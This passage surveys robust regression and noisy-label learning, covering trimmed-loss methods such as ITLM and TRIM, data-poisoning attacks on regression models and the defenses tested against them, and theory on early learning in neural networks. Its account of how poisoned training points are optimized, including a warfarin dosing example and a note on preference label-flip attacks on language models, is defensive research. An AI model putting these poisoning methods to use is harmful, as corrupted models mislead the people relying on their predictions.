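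Shen and Sanghavi also prove a consistency result for the exact trimmed-loss estimator, the model with the lowest trimmed loss. The result covers very general models, including nonlinear ones. As n grows, the estimator's average loss over all the data approaches that of θ*. The result requires a bounded parameter space, some smoothness, and an expected trimmed loss that is clearly higher than at θ* for every model whose average loss differs from that of θ*.

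This guarantee does not carry over to the loop, which can stop at a bad fixed point instead of the global minimum. In the simulation with σ = 1, however, finding the global minimum would not have helped. The corrupted points that survive trimming pull the fit away from θ* even when the loop starts there, so θ* does not minimize the expected trimmed loss. This violates the lemma's last requirement, and the exact estimator would be inconsistent too.

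### Choosing the lowest-loss point in each gradient step

ITLM ranks the whole dataset in every round, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) instead draw k random points at each gradient step and update using only the point with the lowest loss. With k = 1 this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

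If every corrupted point has a higher loss than every clean one, the method uses a corrupted point only when all k draws are corrupted, which has probability εᵏ. For ε = 20% and k = 2, that is 4% of steps. But if the corrupted points have the lowest losses, the method uses one whenever at least one draw is corrupted. This has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, or 36% for the same ε and k, which is higher than the 20% in ordinary training.

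The theory assumes that each point's loss is convex and smooth, that the total loss stays strongly convex without any k of the points, and that all the losses have the same minimum value. For the main results, the true model must also fit every clean point perfectly. Shah and colleagues prove that near the true model, where every clean point has a lower loss than every corrupted one, any point where the method settles has an error of at most

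$$\frac{\varepsilon^k G}{\lambda},$$

where G limits the slope of the corrupted points' losses and λ measures how strongly the clean points pull the model back. The improvement with k is smaller than εᵏ suggests, because λ also falls as k grows. Clean points with above-average losses rarely win the comparison, so they contribute less. With the simplest lower bound that Shah and colleagues mention for λ, the guaranteed error falls only in proportion to 1/k.

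A large k also makes it easier to get stuck far from the truth. For a single parameter, with all the corrupted points favoring the same wrong value, the method avoids every bad stopping point if

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k<\frac{1}{1+\rho^{3/2}},$$

where ρ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among the losses. When all curvatures are equal, k = 2 tolerates ε up to 29% and k = 3 up to 21%. When they differ by a factor of four, k = 2 tolerates less than 6%. With several parameters, one corrupted point much farther away than the others can invalidate the guarantee, so Shah and colleagues suggest filtering out such points first. Exact recovery requires k to exceed the number of corrupted points, which means drawing at least 101 points per step if 100 out of 1,000 are corrupted.

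They also tested a batch version on neural networks, which the theory does not cover. This version kept the 60% of each batch with the lowest losses. With 40% systematic label errors in 5,000 images of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 72.0% to 94.2%. Training on only the correct labels gave 98.0%. With 10% errors, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.8% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 72.3% to 77.8% at 20% errors, but only from 52.4% to 53.6% at 40%.

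### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Against an adaptive adversary, TORRENT guarantees an error of order σ, which is far above the lower limit of εσ. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves that a slightly modified loop has an error of order σε log(1/ε).

The algorithm replaces the squared residual with the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a response is under the model, so the loss suits each kind of response. It first discards the εn responses that are largest in absolute value. Starting with all coefficients at zero, it then alternates between keeping the (1 − 2ε)n most likely points and refitting the model to them. It stops when a round barely improves the likelihood.

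The table gives the error bounds when an adaptive adversary changes only the responses. The last column leaves out unknown constants.

| Model | Error bound | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with Gaussian noise | σε log(1/ε) | 0.046σ |
| Poisson regression, for counts | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 |
| Binomial regression, for successes in m trials | ε√(log(m/ε) log(1/ε)/m) | 0.046 for m = 1, 0.018 for m = 10 |
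| Other models whose variance function lies between two positive constants | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 |

With m = 1, binomial regression is logistic regression, which ITLM's theorem excludes. The inputs must be light-tailed, and ε must be below a small unspecified constant. For Poisson and binomial regression, the user must also supply an upper limit on the length of the coefficient vector. The number of points must be at least of order p/ε², which is about a million for 100 coefficients and ε = 1%. For Poisson regression, the algorithm discards about 4εn points instead of 2εn.

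The proof first shows that when the loop stops, the slope of the likelihood on the kept points is close to zero in the direction of the true model. It then shows that every such stopping point is close to the true model. The clean points contribute a slope toward the true model that grows with the error d. Discarding a small share of them hardly changes this slope, because in light-tailed data no small group of points has much influence on an average. The remaining corrupted points are at least as likely under the current model as the discarded clean ones, which limits their opposing contribution to order ε log(1/ε). The total slope can therefore be close to zero only if d is also of that order.

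If the adversary can also change inputs, corrupted points may have high leverage, and the limit on their influence no longer holds. Awasthi and colleagues then filter out extreme inputs before the loop starts, as Pensia and colleagues do. The error bounds stay the same, but the user must know the covariance of the clean inputs. For linear regression, this is the same algorithm that Pensia and colleagues had already proposed, and their analysis implied an error of order σ√ε, or 0.1σ at ε = 1%. The proof by Awasthi and colleagues more than halves that figure.

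### Fitting, discarding and refitting on the same data

In practice, the same points are used to fit the first model, decide what to discard and fit the next model. Fitting the first model to a mislabeled point therefore lowers that point's loss before selection begins. ITLM's theorem accounts for this by bounding the error for all possible models at once, which requires many more points than coefficients. AdaCRR's proof avoids the problem by assuming fresh data in every round.

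Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, calculate the effect exactly for two successive fits of a linear model. They assume convex losses with a penalty on large coefficients, inputs drawn from one or more Gaussian clusters, and numbers of points and coefficients that grow in proportion to each other. A small set of equations then gives the second model's test error. The equations include a correction for each training point, proportional to the slope of that point's loss in the first fit. The correction would disappear if the second fit used fresh data.

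In one of their examples, which is close to trimming, the data form two overlapping clusters and 20% of the labels are flipped. They fit logistic regression to all the points, discard every point the model misclassifies, and refit it to the rest. The second model is more accurate than the first, both in theory and in simulations with 2,000 coefficients.

The improvement comes even though the selection is crude. The clusters overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would assign 21% of new points to the wrong cluster. If that classifier were used to select from new data, it would discard about 33% of the points, slightly more than half of them correctly labeled. The flipped share of the remaining data would still fall from 20% to about 6%.

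Cui and Lu kept the penalty on the coefficients fixed in these comparisons. They caution that discarding points might not help if one also tuned the penalty, so part of the benefit may come from correcting a poorly chosen penalty. In their experiments on choosing which points to label, the first model overfitted when it had about as many training points as coefficients, which biased the selection and made the final classifier much less accurate.

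### Non-convex models

In most of these results, the loss of each point is convex, although the trimmed loss is not, even in linear regression. Some guarantees exist without this convexity for a single neuron, which applies a nonlinear function to a linear prediction. *Iterative Thresholding for Non-Linear Learning in the Strong ϵ-Contamination Model* (Rathnashyam and Gittens, 2024) analyzes gradient descent on the lowest-loss points when an adversary can change both inputs and responses. For the sigmoid, ReLU and leaky ReLU functions, it proves an error bound of order ν√(ε log(1/ε)), where ν is the standard deviation of the noise. At ε = 1% this is 0.21ν, again without constants. The bound requires on the order of p/ε points.

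Newer networks often use activation functions such as GeLU and Swish, which fall slightly before they rise. According to *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026), earlier techniques for robust recovery, including those of Awasthi and colleagues, do not generally extend to such functions.

For networks with several trained layers, none of these works proves that the loop approaches the model that clean data would give, or establishes how much corruption it can tolerate. The consistency result for the exact trimmed-loss estimator allows non-convex losses, but nobody knows how to compute that estimator for a large network. ITLM's theorem can apply to the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed and their outputs are regular. It does not apply if the earlier layers are trained on the corrupted labels, because their outputs xᵢ then depend on the corruption.

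Shen and Sanghavi's case for using ITLM on whole networks is therefore empirical. In four settings with different kinds of corruption, they found that early in training, networks were more accurate on clean training examples than on corrupted ones. They did not establish why this happens or when it fails.

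## TRIM: trimming against poisoned regression data

The theorems for TORRENT and ITLM assume that the inputs are intact. Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM to defend against an attacker who writes whole data points, including the inputs. TRIM applies the same alternating loop to linear regression, usually with a penalty on large coefficients. Earlier work on poisoning had concentrated on classifiers, so Jagielski and colleagues also devised the attacks they tested TRIM against.

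### The attacks

The clean training set has n points, and all inputs and responses lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds p points with any values in that range, aiming to make the model worse on all new data. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained model, while a black-box attacker knows the algorithm but must use a substitute dataset.

The attacker's problem contains the defender's problem:

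$$\max_{D_p}\;W(\theta_p)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(D\cup D_p,\theta).$$

D is the clean data, D_p the planted points, L the training loss and W the model's error on data without poison. Each choice of D_p produces a trained model θ_p, and the attacker looks for the choice that maximizes W.

The optimization attack adjusts the planted points one at a time by gradient ascent. Moving a planted point changes the trained model, but the gradient of the training loss must still be zero at the new model. This condition gives a formula for how the model's coefficients change when the point moves slightly, and therefore for the direction that does the most damage.

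Attacks on classifiers had changed only the inputs of a planted point and kept its label fixed. In regression the attacker can also adjust the response by small amounts. For least squares, the effect of raising the planted response y_c on the error over the clean training data is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}=\frac{2}{n}\big(f(x_c,\theta_p)-f(x_c,\theta_0)\big),$$

where f is the model's prediction and θ₀ is the model that the clean data alone would give. If the poison has already raised the prediction at x_c, raising y_c further does more damage. The planted response therefore tends to move away from the clean model until it reaches 0 or 1.

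The attack starts from randomly chosen real points with altered responses. Replacing a response y with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1 usually worked better than using 1 − y without rounding.

A second attack, StatP, is much faster than the optimization attack but was usually somewhat less effective. It draws inputs from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the training data, rounds them to 0 or 1, and sets each response to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger loss. StatP needs only rough statistics of the data and the ability to query the model. On the house-price data, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the optimization attack on ridge regression.

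Jagielski and colleagues call the planted points inliers because their distribution resembles that of the real data. Each value is within the normal range, but the response does not match the inputs. The points therefore have large residuals under the clean model, and a trimming method can find them if its own model is good enough.

### The algorithm

TRIM receives all N = n + p points and the number p. It fits a first model to n points chosen at random. It then repeats the concentration step of FAST-LTS, keeping the n points with the smallest residuals each time, until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

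The coefficient penalty is the same for every point, so it does not affect the ranking. Alfons and colleagues had already combined least trimmed squares with the lasso penalty in 2013. TRIM's contribution was to apply trimming to several kinds of penalized regression and to test it against deliberate attacks.

TRIM starts from a single random subset of n points, while FAST-LTS starts from multiple, much smaller subsets. TRIM's subset contains about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, so the first model is usually about as bad as one trained without any defense.

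The five-point example shows how this can fail. With the poison at (10, 0), a random set of four points leaves out the poison one time in five. In the other four cases, the loop ends at a slope of 0.25 instead of 2. Starting from a single random point, as FAST-LTS would, succeeds four times in five. However, this poison lies far outside the clean inputs, which range from 1 to 4. Jagielski and colleagues do not allow such points, which limits a planted point's leverage.

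### What the theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the exact trimmed solution without assuming anything about the data distribution. The bound holds even if an adaptive adversary chooses both the inputs and the responses.

Let M be the mean squared error of the clean model θ₀ on the n clean points. The clean points are one of the subsets that the trimmed objective considers, and θ₀ is one of the models. The best combination of subset S and model θ̂ can therefore have no larger error:

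$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}r_i(\hat\theta)^2\;\le\;M.$$

At most p of the n points in S are planted, so at least n − p are clean. The squared residuals of these clean points add up to at most nM. Dividing by n − p shows that their mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{n}{n-p}\,M=\frac{1}{1-p/n}\,M.$$

If the model has a penalty, the same bound holds when M includes the penalty term.

Jagielski and colleagues give a factor of 1.25 for a ratio p/n of 0.2, at which 16.7% of the combined data are poisoned. If the poisoned share ε is 20%, the ratio is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. In general, the factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 3 when ε is 40% and grows without bound as ε approaches 50%.

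TORRENT's proof for Gaussian inputs applies only when at most about 1.5% of the data is corrupted and no inputs are planted. TRIM's theorem covers far more corruption because its guarantee is much weaker.

It applies to the exact solution, which the loop may not find. In the five-point example, the clean error M is zero, so the exact solution must fit at least three clean points perfectly. At the slope where the loop gets stuck, the mean squared error on any three of the clean points is at least 14.

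The bound also leaves out up to p clean points, or a quarter of all clean points when ε is 20%. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the remaining clean points is close to the error on all of them, because they come from the same distribution. That would be true if the selection did not depend on the model, but the trimmed solution keeps the clean points it fits best, and its error on the others can be much larger.

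For example, suppose 80 correct measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an attacker adds 20 measurements of exactly 100. The exact trimmed solution and TRIM's loop both keep all the planted values and discard the 20 lowest correct ones. The resulting estimate is about 72, although the correct mean is 50. Its mean squared error is about 557 on the 60 correct measurements kept, below the theorem's limit of 1,111. On all 80 correct measurements, it is about 1,312, or 1.57 times the clean error. The ordinary average of all 100 values is 60, so trimming more than doubles the error of the estimate here.

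The theorem limits prediction error but constrains the coefficients only loosely. If a single input has variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a slope that is wrong by d raises the mean squared error from σ² to σ² + d². A factor of 1.33 therefore allows the slope to be wrong by up to 0.58σ, however much data there is. If two inputs are almost identical, the attacker may be able to shift weight from one to the other while barely changing the error. This matters to anyone who interprets the coefficients or later uses the model on data in which the two inputs differ.

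### How much damage the attacks did

Jagielski and colleagues used three datasets:

- **Health:** doses of the anticoagulant warfarin for 5,700 patients, with 167 inputs after preprocessing.
- **Loans:** interest rates of loans on a peer-to-peer lending platform, with 89 inputs.
- **House prices:** sale prices of 1,460 houses, with 275 inputs.

They took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third of them for training, so each model had fewer than 500 clean training points. They raised the poisoned share from 4% to 20% in steps of 4 percentage points and averaged the results over five runs.

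The strongest attack increased the mean squared error by a factor of 155.7. For lasso regression on the house-price data with 20% poison, the attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers led to an error of 0.054, and the best new attack led to 0.369. The new attack had already reached this level at 12% poison. All responses lie between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error of 0.369 means predictions were typically off by about 0.6.

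The loan data were harder to poison. A linear model fits them poorly even without an attack, and the best optimization attack on lasso regression produced an error of only 0.038. StatP did 11% better than that attack, the only case in which it came out ahead. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that planted points have less effect when the clean points are already scattered widely around the model.

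Attacks prepared on substitute data were often about as effective as those prepared on the real training set. They caused between 0.48 and 1.78 times as much error as the real-data attacks, and both extremes came from the house-price data.

Jagielski and colleagues calculated how 20% poison changed the predicted warfarin doses, to show what such errors could mean in practice. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg per week.

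| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, ridge regression | Minimum change in dose, lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper calls these figures averages in some places, but its table lists quantiles. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so a change of 359% must be an increase, and a tenth of the patients would have received more than 4.5 times their original dose. With 8% poison, doses still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

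### How well TRIM worked

For every attack, model and dataset tested, training with TRIM on poisoned data gave an error at most 1% higher than training on clean data. For lasso regression on the house-price data, the error was 6.4% lower, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some unusual real houses. The loop ran for a few dozen rounds at most and took about 0.02 seconds.

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three established methods:

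- **Huber regression** limits the pull of large residuals. On ridge regression it sometimes made matters worse, with an error 3.28 times that of the undefended model.
- **RANSAC** fits models to random subsets and rejects any model that leaves too many points far away. It reduced the error in the same comparison, but only to 4.66 times that of the clean model.
- **RONI**, short for "reject on negative impact", removes points that worsen predictions on a small validation sample. It raised the error of the undefended model by 18%. Removing a single point usually makes little difference, and the validation sample may itself contain poison.

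In the comparisons most favorable to TRIM, its error was lower than Huber regression's by a factor of 1,295, RANSAC's by a factor of 75, and RONI's by a factor of 71.

Huber regression is a weak baseline here because it doesn't protect against leverage, and the attacks push inputs toward the edges of their range. A comparison with FAST-LTS would have been more informative. FAST-LTS minimizes the same kind of trimmed loss from many starting points, so the comparison could have shown whether using a single start hurts TRIM's results.

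The tests also favored TRIM in two ways. First, TRIM received the exact number of planted points, which a real defender would rarely know. RANSAC had the same advantage, because its rule for accepting a model also used that number. Some newer defenses need similar information. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) protects the training of language models on human preferences by removing the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most. The defender must supply K as an upper limit on the number of reversed comparisons.

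The second is that the attacker optimized the planted points against a model with no defense. Such an attacker gains from moving responses as far as possible from the clean model, which also makes the points easier to trim. An attacker who expected trimming would choose points with smaller residuals, even though each would do less damage.

### Nopt and Proda

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stronger attack and a new defense. The attack, Nopt, uses the same gradient method as the earlier attack but maximizes the loss on the whole poisoned training set, including the planted points, instead of the loss on clean data.

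With 20% poison, Nopt led to a mean squared error 1.1 to 4.2 times that of the earlier attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four types of regression. However, Wen and colleagues attribute this advantage to the model's error on the poisoned training set, which includes the residuals of the planted points. An attacker can raise that error just by placing points far from the model, so the higher figures do not show that Nopt does more harm to predictions on clean data.

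Their defense, Proda, draws many random groups of k points. It fits a model to each group, selects the n points closest to that model, and refits the model to those. It then keeps the result with the lowest error. This is essentially FAST-LTS with a single concentration step from each start. Proda also uses the restart formula to choose enough groups that at least one is free of poison with 99.999% probability.

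Wen and colleagues claim that Proda takes logarithmic time, while TRIM can take exponential time. The number of groups Proda needs grows logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks, but exponentially with the group size. At ε = 20%, each additional point in a group multiplies the number of groups by about 1.25, so ten additional points multiply it by about 9.

| Points per group | Groups needed at ε = 20% |
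|---|---|
| 9 | 79 |
| 25 | 3,041 |
| 50 | 806,646 |
| 60 | about 7.5 million |
| 276 | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is for the smallest group that can determine a linear model with all 275 inputs of the house-price data. Wen and colleagues tested the defenses on only the first three to eight inputs of each dataset, citing limits on computation.

TRIM's exponential figure is the worst case under its termination proof, one round for every subset of n points. With 300 clean and 75 planted points, there are more than 10⁵⁵ subsets. Neither paper gives an example in which TRIM visits more than a tiny fraction of them. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, TRIM needed about 21 rounds on average, and one round takes roughly as much work as one of Proda's groups. Their paper reports running times in seconds, but these are the numbers of rounds or groups divided by 1,000, not measured times.

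Proda therefore has a known upper limit on its running time, which TRIM lacks, but it is slower in practice except with the smallest groups. Small groups make it less accurate, because a few clean points may represent the full dataset poorly. Wen and colleagues found that the results became stable when the group size, k, was near the square of the number of inputs. With eight inputs, that would mean 64 points per group and about 18 million groups.

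Proda was also no more accurate than TRIM in these tests. With small groups, its error was higher on three of the four datasets and about the same on the fourth. With large groups, the two methods' errors converged.

These errors don't indicate how well the models would predict new data, because Wen and colleagues measured them on the points that each defense had kept. Discarding the worst-fitted points lowers the error on the rest even if the model is wrong. On the house-price data with 20% poison, Proda's error was 0.005, compared with 0.03 for the clean data. On bike-rental data it was about 10⁻¹⁹, so the model passed almost exactly through every kept point.

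### Tests with more poison

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested TRIM and several other defenses with up to 45% of the training data poisoned. They argue that this much poisoning is realistic when the data come from sensors or other connected devices. Many of these devices are identical, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise the others with little extra effort.

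In a simple simulation, the clean points had one input between −5 and 5, a true slope of 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. TRIM again received the exact number of planted points. It worked when 20% of the points were planted but began to miss some of them at about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the planted points then pull the first model so far that the clean points have residuals just as large. This masking effect also defeats other methods that start by fitting all the data.

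They also used four real datasets, with 13 to 88 inputs and 253 to 9,868 training points. Their attack balances damage against the risk of detection. Even when it was designed only to cause damage, some defenses helped only at low poisoned shares, for example below 15%, and made predictions worse at higher ones. TRIM, Proda and SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients, also mostly gave good results at low shares and poorer ones at high shares. When the attack put most weight on avoiding detection, most defenses were worse than no defense.

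The settings partly explain why these results differ from the earlier finding that TRIM stayed within 1% of the clean model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made the defenses discard 40% of the points regardless of how many were poisoned. When 5% were poisoned, the discarded points included clean ones making up at least 35% of the data, and when 45% were poisoned, some poison had to remain. They also limited Proda to groups of five points to save time. Five points cannot determine a model with 14 or more coefficients, so Proda started from a poor fit even when a group contained no poison.

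The comparison included two defenses that do not rely on an estimate of the poisoned share the way TRIM does. One of them, DUTI, searches for training points that conflict with a small set of trusted data. It performed well on most datasets but poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted points.

The other is their own method, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear model, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and discards points that fall outside a band around the predictions. The band widens when planted points make the data more scattered, so the number of discarded points depends on the data. BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses once the poisoned share exceeded about 20% to 30%. The user must still choose a setting for the band's width in advance, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used the same setting for every dataset and poisoned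 share.

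## Why neural networks fit correct labels first

The early difference in accuracy that Shen and Sanghavi observed between correctly labeled and mislabeled examples does not last. A linear model with many more points than coefficients leaves large residuals on some corrupted points, however long it is trained, but a large neural network can eventually fit every label, including the wrong ones. All the losses are then close to zero, so only the order in which the network fit the examples helps to find the wrong labels.

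### Networks can fit any labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that replaced every label in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained with an otherwise unchanged procedure, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and 9.8% on test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.8% on the test images.

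A larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels even on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with correct labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set perfectly at every noise level, but the test error rose steadily with the noise level.

They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labeling of n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the network had. These results were a puzzle because classical learning theory explains good test performance by a model's limited flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats them as a puzzle.

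### Patterns before exceptions

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real and random data. They trained a network on handwritten digits for one epoch (one pass over the training set) from each of 100 random starting points, then counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real data, the network got many images right and others wrong in almost every run. When random pixels replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Some real images are easy because they share a pattern with many others, and random pixels contain no such patterns.

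In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on separate validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. They also measured the share of images whose classification could be changed by an alteration too small to notice. This share rose sharply as the network began fitting the random labels, so fitting them required much more complicated boundaries between the classes.

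### Why shared patterns win at first

Each training step adds up the gradients of many examples, and a gradient is the direction in which one example pushes the weights. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that networks learn common patterns first because similar examples push in similar directions. If m examples have gradients of equal length, the squared length of their sum is proportional to m² when the gradients all point the same way, but only to m when they are at right angles to each other. A small step lowers the loss in proportion to this squared length, so 1,000 examples with aligned gradients lower it 1,000 times as fast as 1,000 examples with gradients at right angles.

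The same argument applies to label errors. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. The push on the score of class c is then y_c − p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10%.

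If 40% of automobile pictures have random wrong labels, 60% are labeled correctly and each wrong label appears on about 4.4%. The average push on the "automobile" score is then 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the average push on every other score is 0.044 − 0.10 = −0.056. Training on an automobile labeled "ship" pushes its "ship" score up, but training on the other automobiles pushes that score down through the features they share. The network therefore learns to classify the picture as an automobile, despite its label.

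If 45% of the automobiles are instead all labeled "airplane", the average push is 0.45 toward "automobile" and 0.35 toward "airplane". The margin shrinks from 0.56 to 0.10, so the network learns both answers at nearly the same speed.

Chatterjee tested the idea on 60,000 handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer and shuffling the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the images. In every case the network eventually fitted all the labels, but it fitted the correct ones faster. At 25% and 50%, the correctly labeled images accounted for most of the fall in the loss during the first few steps, and the mislabeled ones accounted for most of it once the network had learned the others. At 75%, the mislabeled images contributed more from the start because there were so many of them, but each contributed less on average. Chatterjee judged the evidence for this difference in average contribution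 to be significant but not overwhelming.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, measured the agreement between gradients more directly and found that it was higher among correctly labeled examples. They use this to explain why the losses of those examples fall first and why stopping training early helps.

### Why the wrong labels catch up

As a network fits an example better, that example has less influence on training, because its push y − p approaches zero. Suppose a network gives 95% probability to the true class of every image and 40% of the labels are wrong. The correctly labeled images push the true-class scores up by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 on average, and the mislabeled ones push them down by 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The mislabeled images therefore have about 13 times as much influence, even though there are fewer of them.

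Liu et al. (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that even a linear classifier fits correct labels before wrong ones. Their data form two overlapping Gaussian clusters with some labels redrawn at random, and there are slightly fewer input variables than examples. Gradient descent first moves the classifier toward the correct boundary, so it gets better at predicting the true classes of the mislabeled examples. Meanwhile, the correctly labeled examples contribute less to the gradient and the mislabeled ones contribute more. The updates then turn toward directions unrelated to the true boundary. With so many input variables, there are enough of these directions for the classifier to eventually fit every wrong label.

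The result shows that early learning doesn't require depth or any other feature specific to neural networks. It also suggests remedies other than discarding examples. Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones, which are mostly correct, including for many of the mislabeled images.

### A guarantee for early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can ignore wrong labels completely if training stops early enough. They assume that:

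- the inputs form tight clusters, with all the points in a cluster belonging to the same class;
- each class corresponds to a number between −1 and 1, with different classes at least δ apart;
- the network is wide enough, starts from random weights, and trains on squared loss;
- the share of wrong labels within each cluster is at most δ/8.

After a number of steps that depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples, the network's output for every training point is closest to that point's true label, even if the point was mislabeled.

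With two classes, δ can be as large as 2, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. Ten equally spaced classes have δ = 2/9, which reduces the limit to about 2.8%. The limit is this low largely because the theorem represents classes as points on a line. Li and colleagues randomized half of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, and a network trained with early stopping still assigned almost all training images to their true classes.

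Li and colleagues also prove that a network's weights must move far from their starting values to memorize wrong labels. If two nearly identical images have different labels, the network must turn a tiny difference in the input into a large difference in the output. This requires the weights to move a distance of at least order δ/r, where δ is the gap between the label values and r is the radius of the cluster of similar images. Learning one answer for the whole cluster takes a much shorter move. On CIFAR-10, the losses of correctly and wrongly labeled images were almost completely separate after early stopping when 30% of the labels were random, but overlapped at 50%.

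### What the loss reveals about a label

Neither of these two theorems directly compares the losses of correct and wrong labels. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, do so for an idealized network that minimizes the expected cross-entropy over unlimited data. They assume that errors depend only on an image's true class. The best prediction for any automobile is then the mix of labels that automobiles receive, so an example's loss is minus the logarithm of its label's share:

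$$\ell = -\log T_{ij},$$

where Tᵢⱼ is the share of class i that is labeled j. With 40% random errors, a correctly labeled automobile has a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51 and a mislabeled one has a loss of −log 0.044 = 3.1. If 45% of automobiles are labeled "airplane", the two losses are 0.60 and 0.80. At 50% they are equal, and above 50% the wrong label has the lower loss.

The theorem compares examples with the same observed label. Among images labeled "airplane", the real airplanes have lower losses than the mislabeled automobiles if a larger share of airplanes than of automobiles gets this label. The correct label must also be the most common one within each class. Under these conditions, the ordering also holds for an imperfect network if its predicted probabilities are off by less than half the difference between the two shares.

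The direction of the errors therefore matters. If all airplanes keep their correct label but 45% of automobiles are labeled "airplane", the shares are 100% and 45%, and the order holds for prediction errors of up to 0.275. If every class loses 45% of its labels to the next class, the shares are 55% and 45%, and an error of 0.05 can reverse the order.

Losses from different classes may not be comparable. Suppose 40% of the ships have correct labels and the other 60% are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. A correctly labeled ship has a loss of 0.92, which is higher than the 0.80 of an automobile labeled "airplane" in the earlier example. Selecting by loss across the whole dataset would discard the correctly labeled ship before the mislabeled automobile.

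Gui and colleagues measured these effects on CIFAR-10 by ranking the images by their average loss over training and keeping about as many as had correct labels. When 40% of the images in each class were relabeled as the next class, about 85% of the kept images had correct labels, whether the ranking covered all images together or was done separately for each observed label. When only five classes had errors, with 40% of their labels changed, mostly in one direction, ranking separately for each label raised the share of correct labels from 92% to 95%. With about 45% random errors, the share was close to 95% under both rankings.

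The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it cannot describe memorization. A network trained on a real dataset passes near the ideal predictions and then moves away from them, and the theorem does not predict when that happens.

### The log 2 separation

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyze the whole course of training. They prove that at some point during training, every correctly labeled example has a loss of at most log 2 (about 0.69) and every mislabeled example has a loss of at least log 2.

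Each input has two parts. One is a fixed signal μ whose sign depends on the true class. The other is a vector of d random numbers with variance σ², different for each example and unrelated to the class. A two-layer convolutional network trains on n such examples, with fewer than half of the labels in each class flipped at random.

The network can fit an example through the signal or through that example's own random part. All n examples contain the signal, so their pushes on it add up, except that the mislabeled ones push the wrong way. Each random part occurs in only one example but may be much longer than the signal. At the start, the ratio of signal learning to memorization is therefore proportional to

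$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 d}.$$

Let γ be how much the network has learned about the signal and ρᵢ how much it has memorized about example i. Its score for the observed label is roughly γ + ρᵢ if the label is correct and ρᵢ − γ if it is wrong. In the first stage, γ grows faster and stays above every ρᵢ, so all correctly labeled examples have positive scores and all mislabeled ones have negative scores. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), so the threshold separating the two groups is log 2, the loss at a score of zero, where the network favors neither label.

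In the second stage, the correctly labeled examples have little loss left and contribute little to the gradient. The network keeps memorizing the random parts of the mislabeled examples until ρᵢ exceeds γ for a fixed share of the data, and the mislabeled examples' losses also fall below log 2. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flipping rates. This bound applies to test inputs that reuse random parts from the training set, where memorization does more harm than on entirely new data.

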